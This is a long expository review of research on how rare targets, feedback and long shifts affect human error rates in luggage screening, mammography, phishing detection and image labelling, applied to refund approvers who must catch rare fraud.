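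The closest evidence on the effect of hearing only about false alarms comes from a study of people who heard only about misses. In *The effects of selective feedback on visual search target detection*, an unpublished thesis, de Haan (2019) had 51 people look for knives in X-ray images of luggage. During short training blocks, one group received feedback only when they missed a knife. They became more willing to report a knife (a lower criterion) than people with full feedback or none, and they made more false alarms. They also found more knives than the group without feedback, but that difference was not statistically reliable. This suggests that hearing only about false alarms would make people object less.

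Silence after a wrongly approved refund may itself affect approvers, if they take it as a sign that they were right. Wolfe describes an experiment by Han and Dobbins in which people's criterion rose after they were told that their misses were correct answers. However, this was a memory test with explicit false feedback, whereas a refund approver hears nothing.

If another department handles the complaints, the approver works almost without feedback. Judging by the experiments, the criterion should then rise less, or not at all. There might even be concept change, with the approver starting to see fraud in requests that are merely unusual. This seems most likely after a sudden fall in fraud, for example when the police arrest a busy gang, because Levari's students changed their answers only when the mix of cases changed. An approver who has seen 2% fraud from the first day has no period of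 more frequent fraud to compare it with. Earlier feedback could also prevent concept change. When Lyu and colleagues repeated their experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who started with feedback showed no concept change after it stopped.

The first prediction seems stronger for companies where approvers answer their own complaints. It assumes only that people respond to the mistakes they hear about, as all the feedback experiments suggest. Late news of a fraud is unlikely to offset the effect of those complaints. Caruso and colleagues cite work in which delayed feedback disrupted unconscious learning but not deliberate learning. An approver could therefore know that last month's refunds included several frauds and still be as ready as before to approve the next request.

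An employer could correct the imbalance without deceiving anyone by investigating a random sample of approved refunds and telling approvers what it found. This would take some work, because with 12 misses among 980 approvals, a sample of 100 would contain only about one bad request, and the investigator might not recognize it. Seeded test items would supply known misses with less effort. Employers could also use their existing records to compare approvers who deal with their own complaints with approvers who never see them. If complaints raise the criterion, the first group should refuse fewer requests from a similar mix of customers, and later investigations should find more fraud among the refunds they approved.

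## Airport and cancer screeners: rare targets and long shifts

Most of the experiments so far tested students or other volunteers, who had little training and lost nothing by missing a weapon. Airport screeners and radiologists train for their work, do it every day and know that a miss can kill someone. If training and real stakes protected people from the low-prevalence effect, these professionals would show little of it.

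*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners. That figure doesn't show how much rarity contributes to the misses, because nobody knows how many of the same weapons the screeners would have found if half the bags had contained one.

Jeremy Wolfe and other researchers made that kind of comparison in 2013. They tested 125 American screeners, who searched simulated bags as part of their final evaluation. In the first three blocks, at most 5% of the bags contained a threat, and the screeners got no feedback. In the fourth block, half of the bags contained one, and the screeners learned whether each answer was right. The fifth block was like the first three. The screeners found a larger share of the threats in the fourth block than in the earlier ones, even though they had just finished their training and had every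 reason to do their best. They also did better in the fifth block than in the first three, and their criterion was lower.

The comparison can't separate the effect of feedback from that of frequent threats, because the two were introduced together, and practice may explain some of the improvement in the last block. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that a burst of frequent targets with feedback also worked in the laboratory. It was the only one of seven attempted remedies that helped people find more rare targets, but it also made them raise more false alarms.

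### Rare kinds of threat in a phone game

A particular kind of threat may hardly ever appear, even where threats in general are common. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, studied this with data from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search X-ray-like pictures of carry-on luggage for forbidden items. Medical Xpress' *Screeners miss the really rare stuff* (2013) reports that the data covered 20 million virtual suitcases and 78 forbidden items. Thirty of these items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found them on only 27% of their appearances, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

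Detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency:

detection rate = a + b × log(frequency)

Here a and b are constants that fit the line to the data. The formula implies that a tenfold increase in an item's frequency adds the same number of percentage points to the detection rate wherever it starts. An item that goes from 1 bag in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 would gain as much as one that goes from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The formula must fail for very common items, because detection can't exceed 100%. Frequency accounted for about 92% of the variation in detection between items (adjusted R² = 0.92).

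Half of the bags in the game contained something forbidden, so players had no reason to expect an empty bag. Mitroff argues that a general lack of vigilance therefore cannot explain the result. He suggests that players focused their search on the items they met most often. Becker and colleagues similarly found that people who practised with one letter got no better at finding the other.

The 27% from the game is a poor guide to what trained screeners would do. The game's players risk nothing, and most presumably have no training. Some may not have known what a very rare item looked like, or that it was forbidden, whereas a professional would have studied it in advance. The researchers used the game's own frequencies instead of assigning frequencies to items at random, so the rarest items may also have been harder to see. The game's advantage is its size. A participant in an experiment would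 have to search 20,000 bags to see 20 examples of an item that appears in 0.1% of them.

Fraud also comes in common and rare kinds. Suppose that 19 of the 20 bad requests in the imagined queue of 1,000 are false stories about lost or damaged goods, and that in the other one a customer has persuaded the agent to send the money to somebody else's gift card. The gift-card request is 0.1% of the queue, and an approver who is good at spotting false stories may still miss it. Adding more false stories would not help approvers catch it, and if approvers behave like the players, the extra stories could draw their attention away from the gift card. This inference is moderately strong because approvers also have to decide what to look for. It is limited because a refund file lists the payment destination in words, and a company can tell approvers to check it.

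### Known cancers in a hospital's daily work

The best evidence about professionals at work comes from a breast-screening service in Boston. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms with known answers into the service's regular caseload. Fifty showed a cancer. Some of these were taken a year or two before the diagnosis, and another radiologist had passed them as normal although the cancer was visible in retrospect. The other fifty came from women who had no sign of cancer for at least two more years.

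The researchers gave the test cases fictitious names and added them slowly over nine months, so the share of cancers rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Fourteen radiologists with 5 to 30 years of experience read the cases. The radiologists had agreed to take part in a study, but none reported noticing that a test case was not part of their normal work. Nine months after this phase ended, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a single session of about three hours.

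| | Cancers missed | Healthy women recalled for tests |
|---|---|---|
| Daily work, about 1% cancers | 30% | 20% |
| Special session, 50% cancers | 12% | 27% |

The difference in misses was statistically reliable, but the difference in recalls was not. The radiologists missed 15 cancers in their daily work. In the special session, all six readers found the same seven of those 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. So the missed cancers had visible signs that radiologists from the same practice could recognize.

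Prevalence was not the only thing that changed, though. In the session, the radiologists knew they were taking part in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made the radiologists less motivated and so more likely to miss cancers, but they missed fewer. The study setting could also have made the radiologists more willing to recall women, even if cancers had been as rare as in daily work, because a recall in the session did not send a frightened woman for more tests. Evans and colleagues do not discuss this possibility.

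The results also suggest that more than the criterion changed. The standard equations give a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about −0.3 for the session, and a d′ of about 1.4 and a c of about 0.2 for daily work. If only the criterion had risen, recalls of healthy women should have fallen to about 10%, but they fell only to 20%. With 50 healthy cases, that means ten recalls instead of five, so the difference may be chance. Or radiologists may have searched less thoroughly in their daily work, which would lower the measured d′ because they would miss tumors they never looked at.

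An earlier study by Evans and others (2011) avoided the difference in stakes by testing both high and low prevalence in an experiment. Cytologists, who examine cells for early signs of cervical cancer, judged photographs taken through a microscope. Half of the photographs were abnormal in the high-prevalence condition, and 2% or 5% in the low-prevalence one. A group in Boston missed 17% of the abnormal cells at high prevalence and 30% at low prevalence. A group in South Wales missed 27% and 42%. The two groups saw different photographs, so the figures do not show that either was better.

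The mammography study measured misses in real clinical work but compared them with misses in a laboratory session, where the stakes were different. The cytology study avoided that problem by testing high and low prevalence under similar conditions, though it involved no patients. Since the miss rate rose at low prevalence in both studies, a difference in stakes is unlikely to fully explain the mammography result.

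Professionals may be somewhat less affected than beginners. Misses rose by 13 to 18 percentage points in these groups, compared with 23 points in the 2005 baggage experiment. But the tasks differed, and the cytologists' targets were not as rare as those in 2005, so the comparison is too rough to establish that training helps. Training and experience do not seem to eliminate the effect. Refund approvers should be susceptible too, since they usually have less training than a radiologist and less reason to fear a miss.

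### Why other radiology experiments found no effect

Experiments that David Gur and other radiology researchers published in 2003 seem to contradict this. According to Evans and colleagues, the experiments showed that prevalence did not change how accurately radiologists read images in a laboratory. Health Imaging's *Radiology* reports a later study that also found no evidence that expectations about prevalence affected how well expert radiologists interpreted images.

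The disagreement is largely about what counts as accuracy. Gur's group measured the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). Researchers ask radiologists how confident they are that each image is abnormal. They then calculate the hit rate and false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off, from recalling almost nobody to recalling almost everybody, and plot one rate against the other. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal image gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen normal one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

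If suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, the area depends only on sensitivity:

AUC = Φ(d′ ÷ √2)

The AUC formula does not include the criterion. Stanislaw and Todorov's example reviewer, with a d′ of 2, has an AUC of 0.92 whether quick or slow to object, but misses 7% of targets when quick and 31% when slow.

Gur's group tested whether radiologists could still rank images correctly when disease was rare, while Evans and her colleagues counted the women whom radiologists wrongly sent home. The two results can both be true because a radiologist may rate a mammogram as more suspicious than 90% of the others and still not recall the patient, if the criterion for recall is higher than that. In 2008, Gur's group reanalyzed the 2003 data and found that confidence ratings changed with prevalence in a way that would fit a shift in criterion.

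Some conflicts remain. An unchanged AUC would not predict the apparent drop in d′ among the Boston radiologists. There is also some tension with *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008), which compared how radiologists had read the same mammograms in the clinic and in a laboratory, and found that on average they did better in the clinic. This partly supports Evans's case by suggesting that a laboratory setting does not by itself improve performance. But it also shows that routine work, where cancer is rare, need not lead to worse performance overall. Evans's mammography study covered 50 cancers in one hospital, so its exact figures deserve less confidence than the direction of the change.

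If refund approvers who seldom see fraud can still rank requests by how suspicious they are, a company could ask them to rate each request and send the most suspicious 5% to a second check. It would need to take the top 5% instead of everything above a fixed score, since the ratings may drift when fraud is rare. This would work only if approvers read each file before rating it.

### Mackworth's clock and the long watch

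Approvers may also miss fraud because they have been working for too long. Research on this began when Norman Mackworth took on a commission in 1943 to find out why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar screens, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*.

Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, describe a test devised by Mackworth. For two hours, Royal Air Force observers watched a clock hand that moved in steps and had to report when it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance declined after the first half hour, so Mackworth recommended limiting such work to 30 minutes at a time.

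The double jumps were rare, so his observers faced rare targets and a long watch at the same time. The older experiment with six disks helps separate the two effects. Klein and Feltmate report that people made more hits and more false alarms when targets were more common, which suggests a lower criterion for reporting a target. Rarity shifted the criterion far more than time on task did.

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether time on task also reduces sensitivity. That year, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory attributed the decline to the criterion, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found that sensitivity fell. By the late 1970s, Raja Parasuraman had narrowed the disagreement by finding that sensitivity fell only in tasks where events came quickly and observers had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In 1995, See and colleagues combined 138 conditions from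 42 studies and concluded that sensitivity losses were much more widespread.

The argument has lasted so long partly because observers in these tasks raise very few false alarms. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that this makes it hard to tell which of two possible explanations accounts for a falling detection rate. Suppose an observer starts with a sensitivity (d′) of 3 and a criterion (c) of 1, which gives a hit rate of 69%. The hit rate could fall to 50% because c has risen to 1.5 or because d′ has dropped to 2. In 100 harmless events, the observer would raise about two false alarms if d′ had dropped and probably none if c had risen, a difference too small to support a firm conclusion.

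A manager who finds that approvers miss more fraud in the last hour of a shift would face the same difficulty, and would also need to know how many honest customers they refused in that hour.

For refund work, the brevity of the signals in these experiments is probably more important. Mackworth's double jump lasted only a moment, so an observer who was thinking of something else missed it, whereas a refund request stays on the screen until the approver acts. Broadbent had concluded by the 1970s that detection does not decline when the signals stay in view, and *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction between the vigilance experiments and medical screening, where experts can look at an image for as long as they choose.

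### A million mammograms in reverse order

Researchers could test this on a very large scale in English breast screening, where two readers examine each woman's mammograms, usually in batches of about 35 women. If detection falls as a batch goes on, and both readers work through it in the same order, both will be at their worst for the same women. If one reader starts from the other end, every woman near either end of the batch gets one fresh reader.

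Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested this idea in a year-long randomized trial at 46 screening centers, with 360 readers and 1,194,147 women. For each batch of cases, a computer randomly assigned the second reader to view them in the same order as the first reader or in the opposite order.

| | Same order | Opposite order |
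|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 0.87% of women | 0.88% of women |
| Women recalled for tests | 4.17% | 4.14% |
| Readers disagreed | 3.48% | 3.43% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Records from eight centers had led the researchers to hope the trial would find one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points. The difference was 0.01 points, and the trial was large enough that the 95% confidence interval (−0.02 to 0.04) excluded the hoped-for benefit.

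In 30 of the 46 centers, the second reader could see the first reader's decisions and might have copied them. But the result was the same in the 16 centers whose computer systems hid those decisions. A more serious limitation was that a batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, and the vigilance decrement may take about that long to develop.

The researchers also examined individual readers in an unplanned analysis. The share of women a reader wanted to recall fell from 6.4% at the first case in a batch to 4.6% at the fortieth, while the odds that the reader would detect a cancer hardly changed. Readers evidently became less willing to recall women as they went on, and nearly all the recalls they stopped making were of healthy women.

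### Two hours without a break

The 2024 study used the same data to look at longer sessions. Many readers had worked through several batches in a row, so Taylor-Phillips and colleagues could track their performance over mammograms from up to 200 women, read without a break of 20 minutes or more. Reading that many took most readers over two hours. The team also counted misses, using records of cancers diagnosed within three years of a clear mammogram.

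After adjustment for the women's ages and earlier screening, the recall rate fell from 4.7% at the start of a session to 3.2% at the 200th woman, and the average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. The researchers detected no change in the share of cancers that readers found. They estimate that the difference between the two recall rates would amount to 28,400 unnecessary recalls in a national program that screens two million women a year.

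The study was observational. Readers chose how long to work, and fast, confident readers might have chosen the longest sessions. But recalls also fell when the researchers compared only sessions of similar length. They fell even when readers went through a batch backwards, so the fall isn't explained by easier cases tending to come last.

"No decrement" is nevertheless slightly too strong. The estimated odds of finding a cancer fell by 0.2% for every five additional women. Over 100 women, that would be a fall of about 4%, with a confidence interval from a fall of about 11% to a rise of about 2%. A Norwegian study of 148 radiologists and 610,104 women found a 5% fall in detected cancers over the first 100 cases. This is close to the English estimate, although Taylor-Phillips and colleagues present the Norwegian result as partly conflicting with theirs. The English estimate is too imprecise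 to rule out either the Norwegian fall or no fall at all.

Any loss in cancer detection is small next to the drop in false alarms. In Norway, after 100 cases, radiologists recalled about 10 fewer healthy women per 1,000 and found 0.2 fewer cancers per 1,000. That is about 50 fewer false alarms for each additional cancer missed, although the researchers could not rule out that radiologists had left difficult cases until later.

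Taylor-Phillips and colleagues explain the pattern with the two thresholds that Wolfe and Van Wert proposed for rare targets. They suggest that readers who have been working for a while quit each search a little sooner and require a little more evidence before deciding that a target is present. Time on task would then have much the same effect as low prevalence. This explanation fits their data, but the data don't rule out others.

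A break partly reverses the change. Recall rates started at about 5% after a night away from work and at 4.7% when the researchers also counted breaks of 20 minutes. After a break, breast-screening readers therefore seem to raise more false alarms without finding detectably more cancers. The researchers recommend letting readers work uninterrupted for as long as they choose, up to several sessions of 200 women.

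### Shift length in refund work

Other field studies of professionals give little support to strict time limits. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four earlier studies of real work among more than 600 publications on the vigilance decrement. A wartime report on radar operators found a decline after 30 to 45 minutes, but gave few details of its methods. A later study of 16 radar operators found no decline. The Norwegian study found the small decline already mentioned. In the fourth study, a computer inserted fictional threats into airport screeners' X-ray images. Screeners who worked for up to an hour detected as many of these threats as colleagues who worked for 20 minutes, although there was a decline when bags came through at a high rate.

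Refund requests, like mammograms, wait until someone reviews them, but approvers may have less control over their pace. The mammogram readers could take breaks when they liked and spend as long as they needed on a difficult case. An approver with a quota and a growing backlog is more like the airport screeners with too many bags, so the reassuring results from breast screening may not apply.

There is also a reason to expect a rising criterion to do more harm in a refund queue. Mammogram readers object very readily. About four out of five women whom the English program recalls turn out not to have cancer, so readers can become stricter and lose mostly false alarms. An approver who rarely refuses anything has fewer false alarms to lose. The signal detection formulas show how much the starting point matters for a reviewer with a d′ of 2, in the queue of 1,000 requests with 20 bad ones:

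| Change in criterion | Bad requests caught | Honest customers refused |
|---|---|---|
| From −0.5 to 0 | From 19 to 17 | From 302 to 155 |
| From 1 to 1.5 | From 10 to 6 | From 22 to 6 |

Raising the criterion by the same half-step spares about 80 honest customers for each extra fraud missed if the approver starts out objecting on weak evidence, but only about four if the approver already needs strong evidence to object. If time on task raises an approver's criterion as it seems to raise a mammogram reader's, a long shift could let noticeably more fraud through, even though time on task did little harm in breast screening. This assumes that approvers start with a high criterion and that it rises further during a shift, and nobody has tested either assumption for refunds.

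Rarity is better supported than long shifts as a cause of missed fraud. Experienced professionals missed more when targets were rare, both in an experiment with equal stakes and in a hospital's daily work, and so did airport screeners at the end of their training. Refund approvers would have to be unusual to escape the effect altogether. The evidence on long shifts comes mainly from tasks in which the signal disappears, and it largely doesn't carry over to mammograms, which stay in view. Shorter shifts alone would probably do little to help a company catch more fraud, unless its approvers work under heavy time pressure.

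Evans and her colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely add known cases to ordinary work to measure how many cancers their radiologists miss. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that such cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each mammogram, but measuring misses is a more modest aim than reducing them. A refund company could do the same with old fraudulent requests, spreading them across the day to find out whether its approvers miss more as a shift goes on.

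## Rare attacks in an email inbox

Checking emails for phishing is closer to refund work than checking bags or mammograms is, because the reader does clerical work with written material and the sender tries to make the message look ordinary. The sender of a phishing email poses as a trustworthy source to obtain money, passwords or other valuable information.

Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, gave people a simulated office job handling emails that contained sensitive personal information. Each person dealt with 300 emails, of which 3, 15 or 60 (1%, 5% or 20%) were attacks. According to Roden (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, 30 people in three groups first practised on 20 emails, half of them attacks, and had to spot at least 80% of the attacks to continue. They then worked at their own pace, for about an hour on average.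 The security company Kaspersky, in *Phishing psychology* (2019), puts the number of participants at 33 and adds that all were students. Participants knew that the study was about phishing but not how many attacks to expect, according to *A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021).

Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the emails. Everyone had passed the practice test, so the people in this group missed attacks even though they had just shown they could recognize most of them. But each person saw only three attacks, so one miss changed their score by a third. With about ten people in the group, the result at 1% is based on roughly 30 attacks.

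Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate, as it did with the frequency of forbidden items in the airport phone game. If the relationship were linear, nearly four fifths of the total loss would occur between attack rates of 20% and 5%, because that step covers 15 of the 19 percentage points. On a logarithmic curve, a little over half of the loss occurs between 5% and 1%, because the rate drops fivefold there and only fourfold between 20% and 5%. Three rates are too few to establish the exact shape of the curve, but they suggest that accuracy falls fastest when attacks are already rare.

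### The prevalence paradox

As the software blocks more attacks, the remaining ones become rarer and people miss a larger share of them. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox". Even so, software that blocks nine attacks out of ten reduces the total number that succeed, unless people become at least ten times as likely to miss each remaining one.

In a real inbox, the attacks that get past a filter are probably better disguised than the ones it stops, which would increase the share missed for a reason other than rarity. People may also trust the filter and read less carefully. Kaspersky reports that Sawyer and Hancock suggest trust as an explanation, but Roden quotes them acknowledging that nobody had explicitly studied how rarity, automation and trust are linked. This gap matters for refunds because an approver may trust both the filter and the agent.

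An attacker could exploit the effect by controlling the rate of attacks. *Cyber Vigilance* (Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues, 2016) had already described this as hacking the human instead of the machine. Suppose people miss 30% of attacks when attacks make up 5% of messages, and 40% when they make up 1%. An attacker who sends 15 of 300 messages will succeed four or five times, and one who sends three will succeed about once. Sending fewer messages therefore makes sense for a spy who needs to break into a network only once, but less sense for a fraudster who earns money from every refund. A single fraudster also has little control over prevalence when many others are sending bad requests to the same shop. A gang could lower it by sending many harmless requests, though this would be expensive if each request needed a real order.

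*Cyber Vigilance* also tested how rarity combines with speed. Twenty-four volunteers watched lists of network addresses for 40 minutes and pressed a key when the newest entry matched an earlier one. The share of matches they detected was as follows:

| | Matches in 20% of updates | Matches in 5% of updates |
|---|---|---|
| Update every 7.5 seconds | 89% | 89% |
| Update every 3.75 seconds | 77% | 56% |

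Rarity seems to have mattered only at the faster pace. With six people in each condition, the interaction between rarity and pace narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), so it is only weak evidence that an approver with a growing backlog would be more vulnerable to rarity than one with time to spare.

### When people can barely tell the difference

Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, ran three experiments in which people classified emails as legitimate or not. The figures here come from *Within-Email Visual Emphasis and Phishing Detection Accuracy*. In the first experiment, 75 people had an hour to classify 100, 200 or 300 emails, and a larger load could make the task seem harder. In the second, 54 people classified 100 emails each, of which 5, 25 or 50 were phishing, and low prevalence reduced their sensitivity. The third varied both load and prevalence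 for 72 people, and a high load reduced accuracy when half of the emails were phishing.

The third experiment doesn't rule out that a high load does the most harm when phishing is rare, because accuracy reveals little about misses when targets are rare.

The fall in sensitivity is harder to reconcile with visual search, where rarity mainly moves the criterion. The difference may arise because someone searching for a T knows exactly what it looks like, whereas phishing emails vary and people learn what to look for partly from examples. When phishing is rare, they see fewer examples. Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive elements of learning and discriminability in anti-phishing training*, found that people became more sensitive when phishing was more common in their training, and that their readiness to object also changed. People can learn from an example only if they know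 it is phishing, so a refund approver would learn little from frauds that nobody discovers.

Careless reading is another possible reason. If rarity leads people to skim some emails and pass them, their measured d′ will fall, as it does for the approver who left half of the requests unread. We can't determine from Sarno and Neider's result alone which explanation is right.

Phishing detection was also close to chance in all three experiments. Sensitivity therefore had little room to fall, which makes the results hard to compare with those from visual search. In the second experiment, each person in the condition where phishing was rarest saw only five phishing emails, so each person's hit rate could change only in steps of 20 percentage points. The direction of the change is therefore more informative than its size.

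Near-chance performance would be a bigger problem for a refund company than a raised criterion. The table compares reviewers with different sensitivities in the imagined queue of 1,000 requests, 20 of them bad:

| Reviewer | Bad requests caught | Honest customers refused |
|---|---|---|
| d′ of 2, c of 0 | 17 | 155 |
| d′ of 0.5, c of 0 | 12 | 393 |
| d′ of 0.5, c of 0.75 | 6 | 155 |

A reviewer with a d′ of 0.5 catches only about a third as many frauds as the better reviewer when both refuse the same number of honest customers. Urging the weaker reviewer to be stricter would mostly lead them to refuse more honest customers. Better evidence in the file, such as a record of the customer's earlier claims, could help more.

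Such reviewers may not realize they need help. Sarno and Neider's participants were overconfident, and they rated the task as easy and the emails as not very threatening.

People do respond to evidence in emails, however. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) presents a set of invented company emails with people's judgments of them. Each additional warning sign raised the odds of a correct classification by about 46% in phishing emails and lowered them by about 32% in legitimate ones. This fits the picture of two overlapping curves. An honest customer whose request has several suspicious features would also be at risk of being misjudged.

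### Does rarity matter in written material?

Not all email experiments have found a low-prevalence effect. In a master's thesis, *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, Wei (2023) tried to replicate the earlier findings with real emails, and more of them. Phishing made up 1%, 3%, 5% or 20% of the emails, and Wei found no significant difference between the groups in misses, sensitivity or criterion. The effect may still exist, because Caruso and colleagues count even 20% as low prevalence in their meta-analysis, and a comparison with 50% might have revealed more. But Sawyer and Hancock found an effect over the same range, so Wei's result weakens theirs. No replication from 2025 or 2026 seems to have settled the matter.

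Roden's own experiment found the opposite. Fifty-one people, mostly students, played junior security analysts and decided which alerts to pass to a senior colleague. The alerts concerned "impossible travel", such as one user logging in from Seattle and then from New York half an hour later. Half of one group's alerts were malicious, compared with 4% of the other's. People caught about 90% of the malicious alerts when they were common and nearly 100% when they were rare. Both groups were about equally good at dismissing harmless alerts.

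Roden suggests that seeing many false alarms taught people what normal activity looks like, which made the abnormal cases stand out. Another possible explanation is that everyone saw one malicious alert that Roden had designed to be obvious, which would have had more effect on the results of the group that saw few malicious alerts. The participants also had a written guide with typical travel times, so they could check a suspicious case against a rule instead of relying on an impression. If the guide helped, similar rules might help refund approvers, but the experiment did not test people without a guide.

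Levari and colleagues also used written material, in the experiment where students acted as an ethics board. The results of the five studies are:

| Study | Share of bad items | Change as bad items became rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Sawyer and Hancock | 20%, 5% or 1% | More attacks succeeded |
| Sarno and Neider, second experiment | 50%, 25% or 5% | Sensitivity fell |
| Wei | 20%, 5%, 3% or 1% | No reliable change |
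| Roden | 50% or 4% | More malicious alerts caught |
| Levari and colleagues | A third, falling to about 4% | More ambiguous proposals rejected |

The effect can probably occur with written material, but it looks less dependable than in visual search. The two studies that support it most directly are small, and it isn't clear that they share a mechanism.

Response times add to the doubt about why people miss rare attacks. In visual search, people give up sooner when targets are rare. But in Sawyer and Hancock's experiment, Roden reports, people were slowest at the lowest attack rate. In Roden's own experiment, the group with frequent malicious alerts finished 39% faster. Harmless cases may take longer to judge, which would slow any group that sees more of them. Still, neither study gives reason to think that people missed written attacks because rarity made them hurry.

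### Email users and refund approvers

Most people open their email to get something done, and they think about whether a message is genuine only if something looks odd. *The Impact of Workload on Phishing Susceptibility* (Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues, 2024) recreated this situation by asking 26 people to stand in for a sick colleague who was organizing an event and to fill in a planning spreadsheet from the colleague's emails. The researchers mentioned that people should report suspicious messages but didn't say the study was about phishing. Everyone worked through 15 emails in one 15-minute session and 30 in another, with two phishing emails in each session.

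People spent half as much time reading in the busy session, but they did not click on significantly more phishing links or attachments. Phishing prevalence was also lower in that session, about 7% instead of 13%, because the total number of emails doubled while the number of phishing emails stayed the same. Neither change had a detectable effect, but with only two phishing emails per session, there was little chance of detecting one. A later analysis found that busy people were more likely to click on phishing emails that seemed relevant to their task than on other phishing emails.

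A larger study, *Eyes on the Phish(er)* (2024), also found little sign that workload mattered. The 57 people with a low workload fell for an average of 2.8 out of four phishing emails, and the 58 with a high workload fell for 2.6. The content of the email mattered much more. A request for credit card details fooled 30% of people, while an email that appeared to come from a known sender fooled 88%.

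These success rates probably overstate how often a refund approver would be fooled. An approver's main task is to judge requests, so they don't have to notice something odd before they start judging. In this respect, approvers are less like ordinary email users than like the people in Sawyer and Hancock's and Sarno and Neider's experiments, who knew they were looking for bad emails. This advantage may shrink if the employer mainly rewards speed, because clearing the queue could then become the approver's main task.

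The adversary's role carries over more directly to refund approvals. Fraudsters can learn what an ordinary claim looks like and copy it, just as phishers copy ordinary business emails. Their job may even be easier, because a phishing email often needs a strange link or sender address, whereas a false claim that a parcel never arrived needs no unusual wording. The approver can compensate by checking the order history or delivery record, if the file includes them. More speculatively, the success of the email from a "known sender" suggests that approvers may trust a customer's story more readily because every refund proposal comes from the same familiar agent.

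Approvers also have to act on their doubts. *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* separates deciding whether an email is phishing from deciding what to do with it. People behaved cautiously but were vulnerable because they were poor at detecting phishing. They were less willing to treat emails as legitimate when they expected worse consequences from their actions. Approvers may need stronger suspicions before they hold a request, because a mistake usually loses their employer's money or passwords rather than their own, which an email user may lose.

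## Test items and second reviewers in a blood-cell labelling experiment

An employer worried about missed fraud can put test items into the approval queue or have a second person check each request. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tried versions of both on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Companies use such labels to train AI models. Two of the researchers are affiliated with Centaur Labs, which runs the platform.

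The 290 participants looked at photographs of white blood cells and judged whether each one showed a blast, which is a cancerous cell. A third of the photographs were test items. Participants learned the right answer immediately after judging each one, and their results on these items decided who won prizes of $1 to $30. The other two thirds represented the real work. Participants got no feedback on these photographs, and 20% of them showed a blast.

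For about half of the participants, 20% of the test items also showed a blast, and for the rest, 50% did. Within each half, some people answered yes or no, and others used a slider to give the probability that the cell was a blast.

When 20% of the test items were blasts, individuals missed 35% to 40% of the blasts in the real work and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the harmless cells, whichever way they answered. With balanced test items, they missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, which brought the two error rates much closer together. Epping and colleagues show the size of this change only in a chart, but signal detection theory gives a rough estimate. The midpoints of the ranges above, a 37.5% miss rate and a 12.5% false-alarm rate, correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.5 and a criterion (c) of about 0.4. If balanced test items moved the criterion to zero and left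 sensitivity unchanged, both error rates would be about 23%.

That may be worthwhile when 20% of the images show a blast. Among 1,000 images, people would find about 29 more blasts and raise about 85 more false alarms. In the imagined refund queue, where only 20 of 1,000 requests are bad, reviewers making the same change would catch about three more bad requests and refuse about 100 more honest customers.

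The balanced test items may have helped for at least three reasons. They raised the overall share of blasts that people saw from 20% to 30%, and they changed the feedback, which can shift the criterion. They also changed the best way to win a prize. Only the test items counted towards the ranking, so a participant who wanted to win should have used whatever criterion suited those items. A refund company that paid bonuses for results on test items would create the same incentive.

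### Why a majority can miss more than one person

Labelling companies often ask several people about each image and go with the majority, hoping that individual mistakes will cancel out. Epping and colleagues tested this with data from an earlier experiment, in which students judged blood cells after the experimenters told them what share would be blasts. At 10% prevalence, the average student missed 51.1% of the blasts. The researchers then drew three, five or seven answers at random for each image and took the majority. These groups missed more blasts than the average student did, and larger groups missed more than smaller ones. At 25% and 50% prevalence, larger groups missed fewer.

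To see why, suppose that three people each miss a bad request with probability m, independently of one another. The majority passes the request if all three miss it or exactly two do:

majority miss rate = m³ + 3m²(1 − m)

If each person misses 51% of the targets, a majority vote of three people misses 51.5%, and a vote of seven misses about 52.2%. A majority vote amplifies what most people tend to do, so it reduces misses when each person catches more than half of the targets and increases them when each catches fewer.

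A company could instead let either of two reviewers stop a request. A bad request then gets through only if both miss it:

either-may-object miss rate = m²

For two people who each miss 51%, that is 26%. But an honest customer's request now needs approval from both reviewers. If each reviewer has a false-alarm rate of f, the pair's rate is 1 − (1 − f)², which is nearly 2f when f is small.

A reviewer with a d′ of 2 who misses 51% of bad requests has a c of about 1 and a false-alarm rate of about 2%. In the imagined queue, the rules compare as follows:

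| Who decides | Bad requests caught | Honest customers refused |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10 | 21 |
| Majority of three | 10 | 1 |
| Either of two may object | 15 | 42 |

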